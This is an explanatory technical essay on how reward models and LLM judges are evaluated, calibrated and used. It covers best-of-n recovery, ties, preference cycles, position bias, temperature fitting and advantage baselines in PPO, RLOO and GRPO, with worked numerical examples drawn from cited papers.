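Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference ratings across all prompts and responses. Landesberg shows that this correlation can look good even when the judge is poor at choosing the best response to a prompt.

His main dataset has 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and four candidate responses to each. GPT-5 scored the responses from 0 to 100, and the dataset supplied a reference label between 0 and 1 for each one. Landesberg splits the judge's score S and the reference label O for response i to prompt x into a prompt average μ and a deviation ε from that average:

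$$S_{x,i} = \mu^S_x + \varepsilon^S_{x,i}, \qquad O_{x,i} = \mu^O_x + \varepsilon^O_{x,i}$$

The overall correlation depends on both the prompt averages and the deviations from them, but best-of-n depends only on the deviations, because all the candidates for a prompt share the same average. A judge can therefore raise its overall correlation by giving lower scores on prompts that tend to get poor answers, but this doesn't help it choose among the answers to any one prompt.

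GPT-5's overall correlation with the labels was 0.47, but the correlation between the deviations was only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. These shares show how much each part contributes to the overall correlation:

$$r = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

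The second term is about 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.06, so agreement about which response to a prompt was better contributed only 0.06 of the 0.47. The rest came from agreement about the prompts' averages.

Landesberg measures the effect on best-of-n by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's average} - \text{random average}}{\text{best possible average} - \text{random average}}$$

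GPT-5 picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for guessing, and its recovery was 21.0%. In an example from the paper, four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.74, and a recovery of 21% would close 21% of the gap between that average and 0.90, raising it to about 0.78.

Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt identical scores 66.5% of the time. A trained reward model has a much finer scale and rarely produces exact ties, so it may do better or worse than GPT-5. Its overall correlation could still be misleading in the same way, because Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found large differences between prompts in reward models' scores.

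Candidates that are easy to tell apart can also make a judge look better. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four. A developer should test a judge on candidates that are as similar to each other as the ones it will choose between in use.

Rescaling the scores does not fix the problem. Across five judges, rescaling that preserved the order of the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by about 0.3 percentage points. The overall correlation can still help in choosing between judges, even though it exaggerates how well each one selects responses. Ranking the five judges by it gave the same order as ranking them by recovery, while ranking them by within-prompt correlation reversed two of them.

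### When the highest score misleads

Best-of-n always produces a winner, even when every candidate is wrong. Among the 17 reward models for which Malik and colleagues report detailed best-of-16 results, the highest average test score was 56.4 out of 100. Some failures may have occurred because none of the 16 responses was right, and others because the reward model scored a wrong response above a right one. Rejecting a bad winner requires some standard besides the ranking, such as a reference response of known quality.

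When two responses have similar scores, noise can determine which ranks higher. Retraining the reward model could easily reverse a gap of 0.1. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained small reward models with the same settings, two versions ranked 15% to 19% of pairs of responses to the same prompt differently. Changes in hardware and numerical precision mattered far less, with a correlation of at least 0.9996 between scores before and after the change.

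Choosing the worse of two responses matters little if they are about equally good, but close scores do not guarantee that they are. A reward model may give similar scores to a correct proof and a flawed one because it failed to detect the flaw. A developer can discard pairs with close scores when building training data, or use a second method to decide between the top candidates.

Scoring each response several times helps when a judge's scores vary between attempts. On 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores per response reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two candidates, and only when their scores were close, achieved 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20. An ordinary reward model gives nearly the same score every time, so rescoring adds almost nothing.

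Reported accuracy also depends on how researchers count ties. Suppose a judge rates both responses equally in 20 of 100 pairs and gets 60 of the other 80 right. Its accuracy is 75% if we drop the ties, 60% if we count them as wrong, and 70% if we count each as half right. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that score videos, dropping ties instead of counting them as wrong moved one model from seventh place to second and another from second to fifth.

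### Cyclic preferences

A single score per response cannot represent a cycle, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

Raters' combined preferences can form a cycle even if each rater is consistent. Say one rater ranks three answers A, B, C because she cares most about accuracy, a second ranks them B, C, A because he wants brevity, and a third ranks them C, A, B because she values a friendly tone. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% preference for every pair, when in fact 67% of the raters prefer one answer in each pair. More data from the same raters would not change the fit.

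Lambert notes that the classic argument for summarising preferences in one number, a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes that preferences contain no cycles. He lists cycles among the ways real preferences can break the theorem's assumptions, particularly when choices are complex, but does not estimate how common they are. A developer can look for cycles by having raters compare all three pairs in some sets of three responses.

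### Judges that read both responses

A standard reward model scores each response without access to the other. Some judges instead read both responses and compare them. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt for this, which asks a language model to explain its comparison and then choose assistant A, assistant B or a tie. Such a judge can compare two solutions at the step where they diverge. Because it judges each pair separately, its preferences can also form a cycle, in which it prefers response A to B, B to C and C to A.

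A cycle still leaves no clear winner for best-of-n. Developers can count how many comparisons each response wins, but in a cycle of three, each wins one. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 6 for four candidates to 120 for sixteen (n(n − 1)/2 for n candidates). In Landesberg's test on 40 prompts, comparing every pair took about twice as many tokens as scoring the responses separately, and gave worse selections.

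His results on this question conflict. On another 3,741 prompts, counting wins raised GPT-5's recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of these prompts had a verdict for every pair. GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% in the 40-prompt test but only 21.0% in the main one, so the outcome depends heavily on the data. A developer would need to test both formats on the intended task.

Reading two responses together also introduces order effects, in which the verdict depends on which response comes first. A reward model that scores responses separately cannot have this problem, because swapping the responses only changes the sign of the gap. For a judge that reads both, we can model the effect as a bonus b for the first position:

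$$\text{log odds that the first-listed response wins} = g + b$$

Here g is the judge's preference for that response apart from its position, and b is the advantage of coming first. If g is 0.5 in favour of response 1 and b is 1, the judge favours whichever response comes first. With response 1 first, its log odds of winning are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so it wins with probability 0.82. With response 2 first, its log odds are −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so it wins with probability 0.62.

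The prompt that Lambert reproduces tells the judge to avoid position bias, but the judge may still show it. *Beyond Rubrics* shuffles the responses, which keeps the bias from consistently favoring one kind of response but does not correct individual verdicts. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the log odds for response 1 removes the bias in this model, since (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, the original preference. Other biases may remain, and Landesberg cites research in which comparing responses side by side amplified judges' biases. Using both orders also doubles the number of judge calls, so comparing every pair among sixteen candidates takes 240 calls, while a reward model needs only 16 scores.

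## Turning a score gap into a probability of preference

The Bradley–Terry formula turns any score gap into a preference probability, but raters may not choose the higher-scoring response as often as the formula predicts. The size of a gap depends on how long developers trained the reward model and how strongly they regularized it, so at a gap of 2.2, raters might prefer the higher-scoring response 90% of the time for one model and 75% for another. Developers can measure the error on labelled pairs, and if the gaps are too large or too small overall, they can correct it by multiplying every gap by the same number.

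### Fitting a temperature

The test requires pairs that the reward model did not train on, with labels from the kind of rater whose preferences the developer wants to predict. The procedure has five steps:

1. Score both responses in each pair and subtract the lower score from the higher.
2. Apply the sigmoid to this gap to get the predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response.
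3. Group the pairs by predicted probability, for example 50–60%, 60–70% and so on.
4. In each group, compare the average prediction with the fraction of pairs in which the rater did prefer the higher-scoring response.
5. If the two differ, fit a temperature T that divides every gap, and check the result on a fresh set of pairs.

Suppose the predictions in one group average 90%, but raters preferred the higher-scoring response in only 75% of the pairs. A probability of 90% corresponds to a gap of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and 75% corresponds to log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. The gaps in this group are twice as large as they should be, so

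$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{T}\right), \qquad T = \frac{2.20}{1.10} = 2$$

The same T then applies to every other gap:

| Score gap | Prediction before fitting | Prediction with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 55% |
| 1.10 | 75% | 63% |
| 2.20 | 90% | 75% |
| 4.60 | 99% | 91% |

One group gives only a rough estimate. If it contains 100 pairs, the true preference rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 83%, which puts T between 1.4 and 3.1. Developers therefore fit T to all n pairs at once, choosing the value that makes the raters' choices most probable:

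$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(d_i / T)$$

Here dᵢ is the preferred response's score minus the other's, so it is negative when the reward model ranked the pair wrongly. A T above 1 means the original predictions were overconfident, and a T below 1 means they were underconfident. Dividing by a positive number never changes which response scores higher, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

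Platt scaling, a related method, fits a slope a and an intercept b in σ(a × gap + b). The intercept makes little sense for pairs, because if b were 0.5, two responses with equal scores would each have a 62% probability of being preferred to the other. The two probabilities add up to 1 only if b is zero, and Platt scaling is then the same as fitting a temperature of 1/a.

### Errors that differ by subject

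A single temperature gives the same probability to every pair with the same gap. Suppose the group with 90% predictions contains equal numbers of maths pairs and poetry pairs. Raters prefer the higher-scoring response in 95% of the maths pairs and 55% of the poetry pairs, an average of 75%. With T = 2, the prediction for both subjects becomes 75%. The group as a whole looks calibrated, but the prediction is 20 points too low for maths and 20 points too high for poetry. Maths would need a temperature of about 0.75, and poetry one of about 11.

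Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, give a similar example from weather forecasting. A forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain in two different weather patterns, but it rains on 20% of days with one and 40% of days with the other. The forecasts look right when pooled but are wrong for each pattern.

Developers can fit a separate temperature for each subject if they have enough labelled pairs in each and can tell which subject a new prompt belongs to. They should at least check calibration separately for each subject that matters to them, because these errors may not show in the pooled figure.

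### Calibration of real reward models

Published studies test calibration against different kinds of label, so their error figures are not directly comparable.

Thies and colleagues tested the reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard that had learned from Bradley–Terry comparisons. They left out the Ties prompts, so each remaining prompt had four responses, one of which the benchmark marks as correct. To get probabilities from four scores, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to larger sets. A response's probability of being the top choice is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths:

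$$P(y_i \text{ is the top choice} \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

For scores of 1.2, 3.2, 2.9 and −0.4, the strengths are about 3.3, 24.5, 18.2 and 0.7, and the probabilities are 7%, 53%, 39% and 1%. Adding a constant to all four scores multiplies every strength by the same factor, so the prompt offset cancels. (The paper's appendix prints the formula with raw scores in place of their exponentials, which would give the fourth response a negative probability. A footnote elsewhere in the paper explains that models often output the logarithms of the strengths, which leads to the version here.)

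Each prompt supplies four predictions, one for the probability that each response is the correct one. Thies and colleagues used these to calculate each model's expected calibration error (ECE) with ten bins. Models with low ECE also tended to have high benchmark accuracy. This correlation was strongest for the focus and safety prompts and weakest for maths and precise instructions. The researchers suggest that quality may be more a matter of degree in focus and safety, whereas one small error can ruin a maths answer.

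Part of the correlation follows from how ECE is calculated. Suppose a model gives its top choice nearly 100% on every prompt but is right on only 75% of them. Its top choices make up a quarter of its predictions and are too high by 0.25, while the other three quarters are too low by about 0.083, so its ECE is 0.125. For any model this confident, ECE is half the error rate, so a more accurate model has a lower ECE. The study also used the models' scores without fitting a temperature, so some of the differences between models may be differences in scale that a fitted temperature would remove.

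A method that is well calibrated on pairs can be poorly calibrated on larger sets. In separate experiments with rankings of films and political parties, the same researchers trained one small classifier for each pair of items and applied Platt scaling to its output. These classifiers were the best calibrated on pairs of the methods compared, but calibration became poor when the researchers converted the pairwise probabilities into one strength per item. A developer who wants the probability that a response is the best of four should therefore fit and test the temperature on sets of four.

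*WildReward* trains a reward model on follow-up messages that real users sent to chatbots, which an AI system sorted by level of satisfaction. The model's scores run from 1 to 4. The paper tests it on pairs from RM-Bench, a benchmark in which each pair has one response marked as chosen and one as rejected. It fits Platt scaling on half of the pairs and measures calibration on the other half. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) is 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, another public reward model.

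They also measured accuracy as a function of the score gap. Over all pairs, the model scored the chosen response higher 77% to 78% of the time, depending on model size. About half of the pairs had a gap above 0.2, and accuracy on those was 87%, so accuracy on the other half must have been a little under 70%. A developer could accept the reward model's choice when the gap is wide and send the remaining pairs to a human or a stronger model.

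These results show why a score gap needs a fitted scale before it is converted to a probability. The sigmoid of 0.2 is only 55%, far below the accuracy on pairs with gaps above 0.2. *WildReward* did not learn from Bradley–Terry comparisons, and its scores span only 3 points, so a small gap is stronger evidence of preference than the raw sigmoid implies.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* obtains preference probabilities without using a score gap. Its reward model outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, and the preference probability is the chance that a rating drawn for the first response exceeds one drawn for the second:

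$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p(s \mid x, y_1) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p(t \mid x, y_2)$$

The probability that one response is rated higher than another depends on the spread of their ratings as well as the averages. Suppose the first response has equal chances of a 7 or an 8, and the second has equal chances of a 6 or a 7. The first wins with probability 0.75, and the two tie with probability 0.25. If the scale allowed half points and the model assigned all its probability to 7.5 for the first and 6.5 for the second, the first would always win, even though the averages would still be 1 apart.

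The paper's calibration test, however, measures how well the model predicts quality tiers, not preferences. It combines the nine ratings into three tiers (bad, normal and good) and compares the model's predictions with tier labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. On RewardBench, the ECE was 26.72% for the original 32-billion-parameter language model and 10.62% after training on preferences. Adding tier labels to the training brought it down to 5.18%, which is unsurprising because the test used the same kind of label. However, the model's accuracy at ranking RewardBench's preference pairs fell from 91.3% to 88.9% when tier labels were added.

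### Votes and majorities

All three tests used a single label for each response or pair, which hides disagreement among raters. If a model predicts a 70% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred in a group of pairs, and the labels match 70% of the time, raters may prefer that response 70% of the time on every pair. Or they may prefer it 95% of the time on half of the pairs and 45% of the time on the other half. With single labels, we can check the average but can't distinguish these cases unless we have some other way to group the pairs.

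The fitted probability also depends on how the dataset combines votes. If 70% of raters would prefer the first response, one randomly chosen rater prefers it with probability 0.70, but a majority of three raters prefers it with probability 0.78, and a majority of eleven with probability 0.92. A temperature fitted to majority labels is therefore lower than one fitted to individual votes. Both can be correct, but the lower temperature predicts what the majority will choose, and the higher one predicts what one person will choose. Developers need to know whether their labels record majorities or individual votes before they describe the output as "the probability that a rater prefers this response".

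### Pairs with similar internal states

Even with good labels, training does not treat all pairs equally. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of each training update depends on how far apart the reward model's internal states for the two responses are. If h₁ and h₂ are these states and d is the score gap in favour of the preferred response, the gradient for the reward head's weights w has size

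$$\|\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\| = \big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\,\|h_1 - h_2\|$$

The first factor is the model's prediction error, which should determine the size of the correction. The second is the distance between the two responses in the network's representation, which does not measure how wrong the prediction was. The researchers derive an upper limit on the gradient for the rest of the network, and this limit also grows with the distance.

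The effect on the gap is larger still. A training step with learning rate η moves the head's weights by η(1 − σ(d))(h₁ − h₂). If the internal states stay fixed, this widens the gap by

$$\Delta d = \eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\,\|h_1 - h_2\|^2$$

If two pairs both start with a gap of zero, one with a distance of 1 and the other with a distance of 10, one step at a learning rate of 0.01 widens the first gap by 0.005 and the second by 0.5. Unlimited training could bring both gaps to the log odds of the raters' preferences, but reward models usually get only a few passes through the data, so a pair's gap may still reflect how quickly it grew.

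Xie and colleagues found that the distance between the two responses in a pair varies widely across RewardBench categories. In a typical safety pair, one response refuses a harmful request and the other answers it, so the two texts have little in common. Two solutions to a coding problem, however, may differ by a single logical error. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest average updates. Updates grew with distance even among pairs with similar score gaps.

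Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of the average distance across recent training pairs to the pair's own distance. It raised reasoning accuracy by between 3 and 8 percentage points in all four combinations of language model and training dataset they tested. With Google's Gemma-2B and one of the datasets, for example, reasoning accuracy rose from 75.4% to 80.7%, while accuracy in the other categories changed by less than a point. This supports the explanation that close pairs receive too little training. The main results are for accuracy and best-of-n, so they do not show how much the correction improves calibration. If reasoning gaps are too small and safety gaps too large, the two subjects would need different temperatures.

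### Gaps that ignore the prompt

Part of a score gap can come from the responses alone. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, divide the gap into two parts:

$$\Delta r(x, y_1, y_2) = \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1, y_2) + \Delta r_{\text{related}}(x, y_1, y_2)$$

The prompt-free part of the score gap is the gap the reward model would produce without the prompt. The prompt-related part is the change the prompt makes to that gap. Suppose the user asked for one sentence, and the first response is long and detailed while the second is one sentence. The prompt-free part might be 1.5 in favour of the long response and the prompt-related part 0.5 in favour of the short one. The total gap is then 1.0 in favour of the long response, so the model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer it, even though it isn't what the user asked for.

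A large prompt-free part can be correct, because a fluent answer is better than a garbled one for almost any prompt. It becomes a problem when it reflects patterns in the training data, such as longer responses winning more often. The Bradley–Terry loss falls whenever the gap grows in the right direction, whichever part is responsible. Mao and colleagues therefore prioritize pairs with a small prompt-free gap during training. They tested this on a dataset in which the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs, and report that the model's learned preferences generalized better than those from standard training.

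A temperature cannot correct this error because it divides both parts by the same number. A developer who suspects that length is the cause can add a length term to the formula, giving σ(gap/T + c × difference in length), and estimate c from the same labelled pairs. A negative c would mean that the reward model favours long responses more than raters do.

### Training on the distribution of votes

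Developers can also train a model to predict how raters' votes divide, instead of correcting its probabilities afterwards. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with language-model judges that read both responses and write down a probability. These judges don't give each response a single score as reward models do, but their training target is the same preference probability.

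The researchers compared two ways of spending a budget of 50,000 votes. In the first, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs and trained the judge to write the share of votes for response B. In the second, they collected one vote on each of 50,000 pairs and used reinforcement learning. If the judge wrote a probability p that B is better, and the vote v was 1 for B or 0 for A, the judge received the reward

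$$R = 1 - (p - v)^2$$

Under this rule, known as the Brier score, the judge gets the best expected score by giving its actual estimate of the probability. If 70% of raters prefer B, an answer of 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while an answer of 1 scores 0.70. The judge can therefore learn about disagreement from a single vote per pair, if it is trained on many similar pairs.

The table shows how well the judges predicted the votes on about 1,000 other pairs, each with ten votes. Agreement is how often the judge favoured the same response as the majority. Squared error is the squared difference between the judge's probability for a response and that response's share of the votes.

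| Judge | Method | Agreement | Squared error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | token probabilities | 80.7% | 0.116 | 0.129 |
| Gemma-2-9B | with fitted temperature | 80.7% | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-2-9B | trained on vote shares | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Gemma-2-9B | trained on single votes | 87.1% | 0.076 | 0.088 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | token probabilities | 73.8% | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | with fitted temperature | 74.0% | 0.117 | 0.153 |
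| Qwen-2.5-7B | trained on vote shares | 82.6% | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | trained on single votes | 85.8% | 0.089 | 0.102 |

Single votes on many pairs worked better than ten votes on fewer pairs, for both judges and on all three measures. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of prompts. Fitting a temperature instead of training the judge also worked well and took much less computation. On Gemma, it gave the lowest ECE of any method in the study, although Li and colleagues write that their own methods did best on every measure. Training had a clear advantage in agreement because fitting a temperature could not improve the judge's choices.

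The votes in this experiment came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a randomly chosen persona for each vote. The results therefore show that a judge can learn a distribution of simulated votes, which may be more regular than real disagreement. On a separate set of 1,000 pairs with three human labels each, the Gemma judge trained on single votes agreed with the human majority 73.2% of the time, compared with a published 66.5% for GPT-4. That test did not check the judge's probabilities.

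An ordinary reward model can also learn from vote shares. If a fraction q of the votes on a pair favour the first response, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-d)$$

The gap then settles at the log odds of the votes, which is 0.85 for seven votes out of ten.

### Disagreement among separately trained models

A preference probability may be near 50% because the training data contain good evidence that raters are evenly divided, or because they contain little evidence about this kind of pair. Retraining the reward model several times can help distinguish the two cases. If ten versions all give a score gap near zero, raters probably do disagree. If five versions give a gap of 3 and five give −3, the average probability is still 50%, but the versions predict opposite preferences, and more training data could show which response people prefer.

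Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. They scored the pairs in RewardBench with each model, on a scale from 1 to 20, and calculated the variance across the ten models in the preferred response's score and in the score gap.

| RewardBench category | Mean variance of gaps | Median variance of gaps | Mean variance of scores |
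|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.09 | 0.01 | 4.71 |
| Chat-Hard | 0.80 | 0.24 | 4.95 |
| Safety | 1.56 | 0.85 | 5.56 |
| Chat | 2.37 | 1.38 | 4.22 |

The raw scores varied by similar amounts in every category, with a typical standard deviation of about 2 points. The gaps varied much less, and by very different amounts. Shifts common to both scores cancel out of the gap, as the formula for its variance shows:

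$$\text{Var}(r_1 - r_2) = \text{Var}(r_1) + \text{Var}(r_2) - 2\,\text{Cov}(r_1, r_2)$$

If the ten models' errors on the two responses were unrelated, the variance of the gaps would be about twice the variance of the scores, or 9.4 for reasoning. The actual figure of 0.09 means that about 99% of the variation in reasoning scores was common to both responses. For chat, the same calculation gives about 72%. (Both figures assume that the rejected responses' scores vary as much as the preferred ones'.)

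The variance of the gaps is more informative than the variance of the raw scores because only the gap affects the predicted preference. The ten models agreed far more closely on reasoning gaps than on chat gaps, even though their raw scores varied slightly more on reasoning. A chat gap that averages 1.5 with a variance of 2.37 has a standard deviation of 1.54, so gaps within one standard deviation of the average run from about 0 to 3. If the gaps are in log odds, the preference probability is then between 49% and 95%. With the same average and the reasoning variance of 0.09, the range is 77% to 86%.

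Even when the variance is small, models can disagree about which response is better if the gaps are also small. If ten models' gaps average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance is only 0.01, but one or two of the models may well score the other response higher. This matters particularly for reasoning, because Xie and colleagues found that reasoning pairs receive the weakest training updates. Developers should therefore compare the standard deviation with the average gap, or count how many models score each response higher.

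To include this uncertainty in a prediction, a developer can fit a temperature for each model, convert each model's gap into a probability and average the probabilities. Suppose two models give gaps of 4.5 and −0.5. Averaging the gaps gives 2.0, which converts to 88%, while averaging the probabilities of 99% and 38% gives 68%. The second figure is closer to 50% because it reflects the models' disagreement. The developer should then check the averaged probabilities against labelled pairs, as with a single model, because models trained on the same data can agree closely and share the same mistake.

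## Using the scores in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the reward score of one response at a time. The generator writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a training step makes that response more or less likely. Each score includes an arbitrary offset that depends on the prompt. This offset doesn't change which generator is best, and most training methods subtract an estimate of it.

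### The best generator does not depend on the offset

A generator trained only to raise its score can drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original generator, π_ref. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the usual objective in this form:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

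The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new generator's responses, and β sets its strength. For each prompt, define a new distribution over responses:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective for one prompt gives

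$$J_x(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best generator is π*. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) gives the same formula.

Adding c(x) to every score for a prompt multiplies the numerator by e^(c(x)/β). It multiplies every term of Z(x) by the same factor, so the offset cancels:

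$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')+c(x))/\beta}} = \pi^*(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the original generator writes each of two responses half the time, their scores are 2.0 and 0.5, and β is 1. The best generator, π*, then writes the first response 82% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores multiplies both exponentials by about 148, so the 82% doesn't change. Changing the difference between the scores does change it. Doubling both scores, which has the same effect on π* as halving β, raises the 82% to 95%.

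### Why offsets still affect training

Training can't sum over every possible response, so it estimates the direction of improvement from samples. In the simplest method, REINFORCE, each sampled response contributes r(x,y) ∇ log π(y | x), the direction that makes the response more likely multiplied by its score. On average, an offset contributes nothing, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

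$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,c(x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = c(x)\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 0$$

An individual sample can still be far from the average. Take the same two responses, with one parameter θ that sets the probability of the first to σ(θ). At θ = 0, ∇ log π is +0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. (The KL penalty contributes nothing here, since the generator has not yet moved.)

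| Scores | Update if the first is sampled | Update if the second is sampled | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 0.5 | +1.00 | −0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 102.0 and 100.5 | +51.00 | −50.25 | 0.375 | 50.625 |
| 0.75 and −0.75 | +0.375 | +0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |

With the original scores, estimating the average gradient to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 280 samples. After adding 100 to every score, it takes about 1.8 million. Subtracting the average score of 1.25 instead removes the noise completely, but only because there are two equally likely responses.

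A number subtracted from the scores in this way is called a baseline. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, show that with the generator's average score as the baseline, the gradient depends only on score gaps:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x)\big]$$

Training with single scores is therefore equivalent, on average, to comparing each response with another response to the same prompt. How closely the two match in practice depends on the baseline.

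### Four baselines

The crudest baseline is a single constant for all prompts. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's scores this way. It removes the general level of the scores but not the differences between prompts. Suppose prompt A's responses score 2.0 and 0.5, and prompt B's score −1.0 and −2.5. Subtracting the overall average of −0.25 gives 2.25 and 0.75 for A, and −0.75 and −2.25 for B. Training then makes every sampled response to A more likely and every sampled response to B less likely, including B's better one. These errors average out only over many samples.

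InstructGPT also used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the generator's probabilities. PPO usually has a value function, a second network that predicts the score from the prompt and the text written so far. Instead of the score, the update uses the advantage, which is the actual outcome minus the predicted one. A good value function would predict about 1.25 for prompt A and −1.75 for prompt B, so subtracting its predictions removes each prompt's offset.

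However, the value function has to learn those offsets first. If it still predicts 0 for prompt A, both responses have positive advantages, and training reinforces whichever one the generator writes. Wu and colleagues point out that PPO can therefore produce different generators from two reward models with identical preference information. Training a value function also takes a lot of compute, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

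Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) needs no second network. The generator writes G responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average score of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

For scores of 1.2, 3.2, 2.9 and −0.4, the response that scored 3.2 has a baseline of 1.23, the mean of the other three scores, and an advantage of 1.97. The four advantages are −0.70, 1.97, 1.57 and −2.83. An offset shared by all the responses shifts each score and its baseline equally, so it cancels exactly, starting with the first training step. With two responses, the advantages are the score gap and its negative. Wu and colleagues' method also trains on the gap between two responses, and they report that it achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than PPO.

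Subtracting the average score of all G responses in a group, including the response itself, gives the same advantages as subtracting the average of the other responses, multiplied by (G − 1)/G. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this. The factor is the same for every response, so changing the learning rate can compensate for it.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero reasoning model, subtracts the group average and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

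$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here r̄ is the group's average score and s is its standard deviation. Subtracting r̄ removes the offset, and dividing by s removes the spread. Scores of 1.1 and 0.9 have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Scores of 3 and −1 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so their advantages are also +1 and −1.

| Scores | Leave-one-out | Group mean only | GRPO |
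|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 0.9 | +0.2 and −0.2 | +0.1 and −0.1 | +1 and −1 |
| 3 and −1 | +4 and −4 | +2 and −2 | +1 and −1 |
| 101.1 and 100.9 | +0.2 and −0.2 | +0.1 and −0.1 | +1 and −1 |

In Bradley–Terry terms, a gap of 0.2 means that 55% of raters would prefer the better response, and a gap of 4 means that 98% would. GRPO gives both gaps the same weight. Vojnovic and Yun prove that in groups of two the advantage is always the sign of the gap. Larger groups preserve the relative distances between scores, but a group whose scores differ by hundredths still gets the same total weight as one whose scores differ by whole points. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but it is typically too small (0.0001 in one recent experiment) to make a difference unless the scores are nearly identical.

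GRPO also leads to a different final generator from the π* derived above. Vojnovic and Yun show that recovering π* would require both dropping the division and replacing GRPO's version of the KL penalty, which has a different gradient from the ordinary one.

### The argument over the division

Liu and colleagues proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which drops the division by each group's standard deviation. They studied maths training in which a program marks each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not. Very easy or very hard questions produce groups with nearly identical marks and therefore small standard deviations. Dividing by these small numbers gives such questions extra weight, which the researchers call a question-level difficulty bias. They add that normalization is common in reinforcement learning but usually uses one standard deviation for a whole batch, which doesn't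 change the questions' relative weights.

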